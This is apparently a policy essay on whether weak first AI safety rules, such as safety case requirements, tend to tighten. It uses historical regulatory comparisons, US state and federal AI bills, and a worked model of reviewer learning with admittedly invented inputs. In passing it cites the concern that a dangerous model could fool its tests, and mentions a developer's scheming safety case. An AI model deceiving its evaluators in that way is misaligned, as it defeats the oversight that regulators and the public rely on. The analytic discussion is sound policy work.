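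The Toxic Substances Control Act, also from 1976, let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. To order tests of one, the EPA usually had to show first that it might be dangerous, which was hard to do without the tests. In almost 40 years the agency required testing of about 200 existing chemicals and restricted five. One of the five was asbestos, but in 1991 a court threw out most of that ban, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that a ban was the least burdensome option, and the ruling discouraged further attempts.

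Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It dropped the test that had defeated the asbestos ban and told the EPA to work through existing chemicals on a schedule. The chemical industry supported the change, partly because states had begun writing their own rules and companies preferred one national system.

### What separates the four

| | Carbon market | Car exhaust | Medical devices | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
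| **Did the rule produce evidence of its own faults?** | Yes, verified emissions every year | Yes, tests of new models and readings of city air | Little, since most devices needed no clinical trial | Little, since the EPA needed evidence of risk before it could order tests |
| **Did early permission run out?** | Pilot permits expired after 2007 | Limits applied afresh to each model year | No, and each cleared device could justify another | No, unless the EPA acted on a particular chemical |
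| **What happened if officials did nothing?** | The trading period ended and governments had to set a new cap | The stricter limit took effect | The shortcut stayed open | The chemical stayed on sale |
| **Who gained from a stricter rule?** | Governments, from selling permits | Makers of pollution controls | Few companies | Few companies, until states wrote their own rules |

Neither accidents nor a capable agency, two things often credited with tightening rules, explains why some of these rules tightened and others didn't. Accidents also happened under the rules that stayed weak, and the recall of hip implants led to a stricter rule for hip implants and little else. The EPA ran both the car emission limits, which tightened, and the chemicals law, which didn't. Its staff learned a lot about chemicals over those decades, but the statute gave them few ways to use that knowledge. This counts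 against expecting a weak safety case requirement to improve once officials become skilled.

The four cases were chosen because they turned out memorably well or badly, so they can't show how weak first rules usually turn out. Nobody has counted all such rules and checked what became of them, and many must have lapsed without being studied. With so few cases, almost any set of conditions will fit. A simpler explanation also fits these four: instruments can measure exhaust and carbon dioxide, while the harm a device or chemical will do is much harder to establish in advance. If that is the real difference, the outlook for AI is worse, because nobody can measure a model's safety the way they can measure emissions. Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when one looks. The carbon market looked like a failure in 2007, and the chemicals law did tighten after 40 years.

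### American AI laws since 2024

The American sequence began with SB 1047, a strict bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law. It had some of the force of a safety case regime because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Measure | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** | A written safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
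| **California SB 53** | A published safety framework, a report at each release, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Similar duties, with notice of incidents within 72 hours, registration and a dedicated state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Similar duties, plus yearly compliance audits | Takes effect in 2027, with audits from 2028 |
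| **New York's RAISE Act 2.0** | State-licensed examiners, yearly audits, quarterly reports on automated AI research, and state power to limit computing resources | Introduced in October 2026 |

Since the veto of SB 1047, each new state law has required a little more than the one before, but the states have restored only part of what that bill contained. Illinois will require audits four years after California's legislature first voted for them, and no state forbids an unsafe release.

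New York's first AI safety law shows how a weak precedent can make the next rule weaker. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred unreasonably risky releases, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations with the governor, legislators dropped the ban, adopted much of the wording of California's law, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

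Other laws and bills have also copied California's thresholds. New York's definition of a catastrophe uses the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), as does Anthropic's draft federal bill. Utah's failed HB 286 borrowed the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). None of these numbers is based on experience with the rules, but each law or bill that copies them makes them harder to change.

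RAISE Act 2.0 would break from that pattern. It would cover any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including rich companies with no product on sale, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also charge fines by the day. A repeat violation lasting 30 days would cost $90 million at $3 million a day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York.

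State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the stricter bill two months before the first act takes effect, so company filings under that act can't have prompted it. They cited recent AI incidents. The original law did help by creating DIGIT, the office that would run the stricter regime. But the new bill has not become law, and the governor negotiated a weaker version of the last one.

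### Whether these laws can produce their own corrections

A law that works like the carbon market has to collect evidence of its own faults. California's and New York's laws may miss much of it. California's reporting threshold was too high to catch the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's definition of an incident counts losing control of a model when this causes death or bodily injury, so a similar attack might go unreported there too. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so only officials can learn from them.

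The state does plan to test models itself. More than 80 scientists will contribute to the research centre at Binghamton University, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, and The Paypers reported that the centre has $55 million in funding. Engadget noted a possible weakness, that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. If Larch's developer published a summary saying its biology trial had found no significant gain, the centre could test the released model but couldn't see that the trial had only 60 volunteers.

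The laws do better on the second condition, because no state approves models and so no developer holds a permission that outlasts the rule. They do worse on the third, because almost every stricter step needs a new vote. Illinois's law sets a start date for audits, which is the closest any state has come to the dated limits Congress set for cars.

Some companies would gain from stricter rules. Auditors will have a business to protect once Illinois begins requiring audits. Anthropic has promoted its proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June 2026, a spokesperson told The Business Times, and it already does much of the testing the proposals would require. OpenAI has also asked for national regulation. Both may partly want competitors to bear the same costs they do, as the independent device makers of 1964 wanted to sell devices, but selfish motives can still lead companies to support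 stricter rules.

Trade groups are pushing against tighter rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it.

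### Whether a federal law would be a floor or a ceiling

The largest threat to stricter state requirements is a weak federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Two months later the White House called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the state senate, even though a Republican had written it and it required little more than published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

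In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing such preemption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association, replied that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That is a fair worry about AI rules in general, but it hardly applies to laws that cover only a few of the richest developers.

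The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, much as federal limits on car emissions left California free to go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

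The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That puts the burden of proving the risk on the government, as the chemicals law did, and a secretary who has only the developer's account of a model may struggle to prove it. The bill's audits could supply some of the missing evidence.

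Demand for federal rules has grown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But some voters were thinking about electricity bills and local construction, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Proposals range from audits to a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is about to enter Congress and wants independently verified safety standards.

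### Europe's postponement

The EU started with a demanding law and then delayed part of it. Duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The technical standards had come late and national authorities weren't ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

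The delay does not affect the duties on frontier models, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on schedule. It still shows a risk of skipping the weak stage, because a strict rule may start late if the standards and officials it depends on are not in place. Whether the EU has weakened its law is a matter of opinion. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a lawyer who thinks the AI Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said the EU had only bought time.

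The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so every month of delay adds more exempt systems. The 1976 chemicals law similarly exempted whatever was already on sale. AI systems usually change faster than chemicals, which should limit the damage, but a company might put off improvements to keep its exemption.

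### What companies have promised

Companies loosened their own commitments first. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic limited its pledge to pause to cases where it had a significant lead. Neither company wanted to wait while others carried on, and a company has a strong reason to reconsider a promise that its competitors don't keep.

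California's law may add to that pressure. It penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum for what they must promise, so companies can reduce their legal risk by making vaguer or less ambitious promises. Anthropic's new policy came out the month after the law took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law influenced it, and the policy's own terms suggest competition was the reason.

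After the attack on Hugging Face, commitments became stricter again. OpenAI introduced safety cases for frontier training, and Anthropic gave METR's evaluators nearly the access an employee has. The companies took these steps when public attention was highest, and they can undo them as easily as Anthropic undid its pledge.

### What a weak AI rule is worth

Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. He thinks weak rules can do little about such a system directly, because a model capable of killing everyone could also fool its tests. He calls a duty to publish safety frameworks a minor win, because most leading companies already publish them and will drop them when they become inconvenient. The duty may even lead companies to write weak frameworks to avoid being bound by them.

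Dickens thinks weak rules are valuable mostly for what they make possible. They can help a government learn who is able to build dangerous systems, settle which office will oversee them, and discover frightening behaviour before a disaster. This is close to the argument for early safety cases, but Dickens is unsure about its central step, that weak rules lead to strong ones. Some have and others haven't, and where they have, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. The best study he found, from 1983, pooled experiments on whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a bigger one, and its results were mixed. Those experiments tested individuals, so they are weak evidence about legislatures. He also worries about regulation fatigue, when politicians feel that they have already acted.

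He supports bills like SB 53 anyway, because they aren't competing with stronger ones. That was true in California, where the governor had already vetoed the stronger bill, but less true in New York, where California's text replaced a stricter one. Whether a weak safety case rule would crowd out a better one therefore depends partly on what alternatives legislators have. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", which suggests that a light rule can win support that a strict one can't. Some of that support may disappear when legislators propose a stricter rule.

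A safety case requirement could also repeat the mistake of the medical device shortcut. Suppose Larch's developer releases four successors, and each time argues that the new model raises untrained people's success in the laboratory by only 3 percentage points over the previous model, which the office had not objected to. By the fourth release the gain over Larch is 12 points, above the company's own threshold of 10, though no single case has reported a problem. Developers already argue by resemblance, as Google DeepMind did when it briefly extended its scheming case to the tested models' successors. A first law could prevent this by requiring every case to start from the same fixed comparison, such as web search alone, and by stating that an office's lack of objection to one model is not evidence in the next model's case. Developers could adapt to these rules easily at the start, when there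 are few old cases to rely on, but the rules would be much harder to introduce after several years of filings.

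## How likely entrenchment must be before waiting is better: a worked calculation

Lawmakers can't estimate how likely a safety case requirement is to become entrenched from the few weak first rules that people have studied closely. They can still calculate how likely entrenchment would have to be for waiting to be better. The model here is only an illustration, because its inputs are invented, but it helps identify which disagreements matter most.

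### The model

Suppose a reviewer receives a safety case with a fatal flaw, such as one that ignores trained microbiologists. Let d(n) be the chance that she catches it after practising on n earlier cases:

d(n) = 0.8 − 0.5 × exp(−n/20)

With no practice, the reviewer catches 30% of fatally flawed cases. Each review closes about 5% of the gap between her current rate and a ceiling of 80%, so she improves more from early reviews than from later ones.

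Let q be the chance that the weak first standard becomes entrenched. If it does, she catches only 20% of fatally flawed cases no matter how much she has practised, because the office accepts anything that resembles what it accepted before. A beginner would catch more, because a beginner reads the argument afresh.

With a requirement, her expected detection rate is (1 − q) × d(n) + q × 0.2. Without one, she practises on m cases that developers share voluntarily, and her rate is d(m). Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the break-even point:

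q* = (d(n) − d(m)) / (d(n) − 0.2)

The numerator is the gain from the extra practice, and the denominator is what a practised reviewer would lose through entrenchment. If the chance of entrenchment is above q*, waiting is better.

The table assumes that a requirement produces a dozen cases a year. One person could realistically get that much practice, with three cases open at a time if they worked at the pace of Barrett and colleagues' team.

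| Time before dangerous models arrive | Reviews with a requirement | Reviews without one | Detection with a requirement, if the standard isn't entrenched | Detection without one | Break-even chance of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two years** | 24 | 0 | 65% | 30% | 78% |
| **Two years** | 24 | 12 | 65% | 53% | 28% |
| **Four months** | 4 | 0 | 39% | 30% | 48% |
| **Four months** | 4 | 2 | 39% | 35% | 23% |

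### What the break-even point depends on

The break-even point depends most on what would happen without a requirement. It falls from 78% with no practice to 28% with 12 voluntary reviews over two years. If the chance of entrenchment were 50%, the expected detection rate with a requirement would be 42%, compared with 30% if waiting brought no practice and 53% if it brought 12 voluntary reviews. Two people who agree about the risk of entrenchment could therefore disagree about the law because one of them expects companies to keep sharing their cases.

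The voluntary reviews count only if the people who do them later judge the cases that matter. If METR's staff did those reviews but officials made the decisions, the 78% figure would be more accurate.

The second row also assumes that required reviews replace the voluntary ones. If the reviewer did both, she would have done 36 reviews and the break-even point would be 37%. That is still far below 78%, because she learns the most from the first dozen reviews, which she would do anyway.

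Entrenchment counts against a requirement only if the entrenched system is worse than the alternative. Suppose reviewers under an entrenched standard did as well as beginners, catching 30%. With no voluntary reviews, entrenchment would do no harm even if it were certain, because the reviewers would have been beginners anyway. With 12 voluntary reviews, the break-even point would rise only to 35%. So critics have to show both that a weak standard would stick and that reviewers would have done better without it.

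Practice helps less if dangerous models arrive soon. Four months of required reviews add only about 9 percentage points to a beginner's detection rate, and entrenchment would take away 10, so the break-even chance of entrenchment is near one half. If dangerous models arrived on the day the law took effect, there would be no gain yet, and any chance of entrenchment would count against the law. But a standard also takes time to become entrenched. After four months, Larch's developer would have few old cases to cite as precedents, so the chance of entrenchment should be lower too.

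### Whether reviewers improve as the curve assumes

Research on learning gives some support to the curve's shape. On an exponential curve like this one, people close the same share of the remaining gap each time they practise. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains that many theories instead predict a power law, in which that share shrinks. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that Heathcote and colleagues analysed 24 experiments in which 475 people learned skills, and that the exponential curve fitted more than 80% of the individual cases better. Averaging the individuals' data made the power law seem to fit better than it did.

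An office's reviewers learn at different speeds, so their average detection rate might follow a power law, which would make waiting look better. On a power-law curve with the same starting point, ceiling and detection rate after 24 reviews, the detection rate is already 57% after 12. With 12 voluntary reviews, the break-even point falls from 28% to 18%, because more of the improvement has already happened during those reviews.

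Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed the learning curves of 25,280 people on four mental tasks and found that learning came in stages, with a brief drop in performance between them. A reviewer's performance might drop in a similar way when they move from inability arguments to claims about monitoring, just as the stakes rise.

The size of the improvement in the model is harder to defend than its shape. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* found that pupils in Chinese schools who practised a musical pitch got it right 66% of the time at first and 73% on the thirtieth attempt. In the model, a reviewer goes from 30% to 69% over the same number of attempts.

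Peer review of scientific papers is a closer comparison, because the reviewer has to find faults in someone else's argument. In a trial reported by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ each received three papers with nine major errors planted in each. They found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third.

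These figures are close to the model's first three, which run from 30% to 35%, but the similarity is misleading. The reviewers read three different papers, and some had training in between. More importantly, they were already reviewing for the BMJ, so 30% may be what fairly experienced reviewers achieve rather than where beginners start. The researchers also said that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors related to a study's context. Leaving trained microbiologists out of Larch's case is a comparable mistake, because the trial it rests on could be faultless.

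Reviewers who find only a third of the errors may still catch more than a third of the bad papers, because one fatal error is enough to reject a paper. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it had spotted that its randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it.

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (Cochrane, 2023) reviewed ten trials and concluded that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews, though Cochrane had little confidence in most of the evidence. In one trial, probably the BMJ one, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. If two years of reviewing safety cases improved officials' detection rate by the same proportion, it would rise from 30% to 36%. The break-even point would then be 38% with no voluntary reviews, and 19% if voluntary reviews produced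 half the improvement.

Experience doesn't seem to improve reviewing much more than training does. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and training in statistics didn't predict better reviews, and reviewers less than ten years out of training did somewhat better than those further out. The journal had stopped using people whose reviews were regularly poor, which would make any effect of experience harder to see. But *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, describes a later study that followed a journal's reviewers for 14 years and found that most received lower scores over time. Possible reasons include competing priorities and editors who came to expect more.

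### What happens in offices that approve things

Government reviewers have incentives that journal reviewers lack, and these can make them worse at reviewing as they gain experience. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed nearly 10,000 US patent applications filed in January 2001. Examiners with at least eight years' experience were 11 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than those in their first two years. They also cited fewer earlier inventions, which suggests that they searched less. The experienced examiners granted more of the applications that the European Patent Office had rejected, but the two groups didn't differ on those it had approved.

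Lemley and Sampat found no sign that experienced examiners received easier applications. They did not say which examiners were right, because the European office makes mistakes too. *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* found no evidence that an examiner's experience affected whether a court later ruled the patent invalid. That result fits a flat learning curve better than a falling one, although courts rule only on litigated patents.

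The American patent office gave examiners credit for issuing first decisions and closing cases, but not for searching thoroughly. It also expected senior staff to work faster and let them approve applications without a colleague's review. An office for safety cases could avoid these incentives, but it would face pressure from launch dates instead. If practice made reviewers more lenient, a requirement would do harm even if entrenchment were impossible.

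The number of different developers a reviewer sees may matter as well. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied American inspections of medical device factories. Inspection results predicted later product recalls, but became unreliable as the inspector gained experience with a factory. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The study covered 4,767 inspections, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), and the researchers recommended rotating inspectors.

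There are only about six frontier developers, so a reviewer who handled 24 cases would see each company about four times. The model counts her fourth case from Larch's developer as just as much practice as her first. An office could rotate its staff between companies, but each reviewer would then know less about the company she was reviewing.

There is better evidence that regulators get faster. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% longer (about 7.2 months) in approval than later ones, and that the delay was largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. Familiarity therefore seems to speed up review, but we can't conclude from this that reviewers also catch more faults.

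Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe regulators learning over a much longer period. US drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block a drug before sale. Regulators gained that power in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. This history supports starting with a lighter rule. But Carpenter and Ezell say the changes depended heavily on particular crises and on advances in pharmacology and statistics, so much of the improvement came from outside the regulator. They also find no evidence that regulation improves steadily.

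If AI science improves in the same way, reviewers will get better with or without a requirement. Suppose new methods added 10 percentage points to the detection rate either way, except in an office stuck with an entrenched standard. With no voluntary reviews, the break-even probability of entrenchment would fall from 78% to 64%, because a stuck office would also miss out on those 10 points.

### What the model leaves out

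The calculation includes only what reviewers learn. A requirement could also change how many flawed AI models developers build and how much researchers discover. The table starts from the two-year case with 12 voluntary reviews, where the break-even point is 28%, and changes one assumption at a time. The sizes of these changes are again invented.

| What the model leaves out | Example | New break-even point | Favours |
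|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers learn** | Writing cases leads them to submit a tenth fewer fatally flawed ones | 39% | A requirement |
| **Cases lead to research** | New tests add 5 points to the practised reviewer's detection rate | 35% | A requirement |
| **Safety staff are diverted** | Developers submit a tenth more fatally flawed cases | 18% | Waiting |
| **Reviewers improve less** | Practice helps half as much as the curve assumes | 23% | Waiting |

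The effects of developer learning and diverted staff could easily cancel out, since both depend on what the safety team does with its time. Developers might also learn to write more persuasive cases without building safer models, which would lower the reviewer's detection rate.

The calculation also treats every missed flaw as equally bad. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI risks might be hard to escape once they occur, which limits how far a regulator can rely on trial and error. Even the reviewer with experience of 24 cases misses about a third of fatally flawed cases. Someone who thinks a single miss could be catastrophic may find both options unacceptable and want to stop such AI models from being released at all.

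Finally, catching a flaw helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose companies fixed half of the flaws that voluntary reviewers found and three-quarters of those that officials found under a legal requirement. The break-even point with 12 voluntary reviews would then rise from 28% to 67%, a bigger change than any in the table. If companies could ignore the requirement as easily as a voluntary review, and so fixed the same share of flaws in both situations, the break-even point would stay at 28%, although the choice would matter less.
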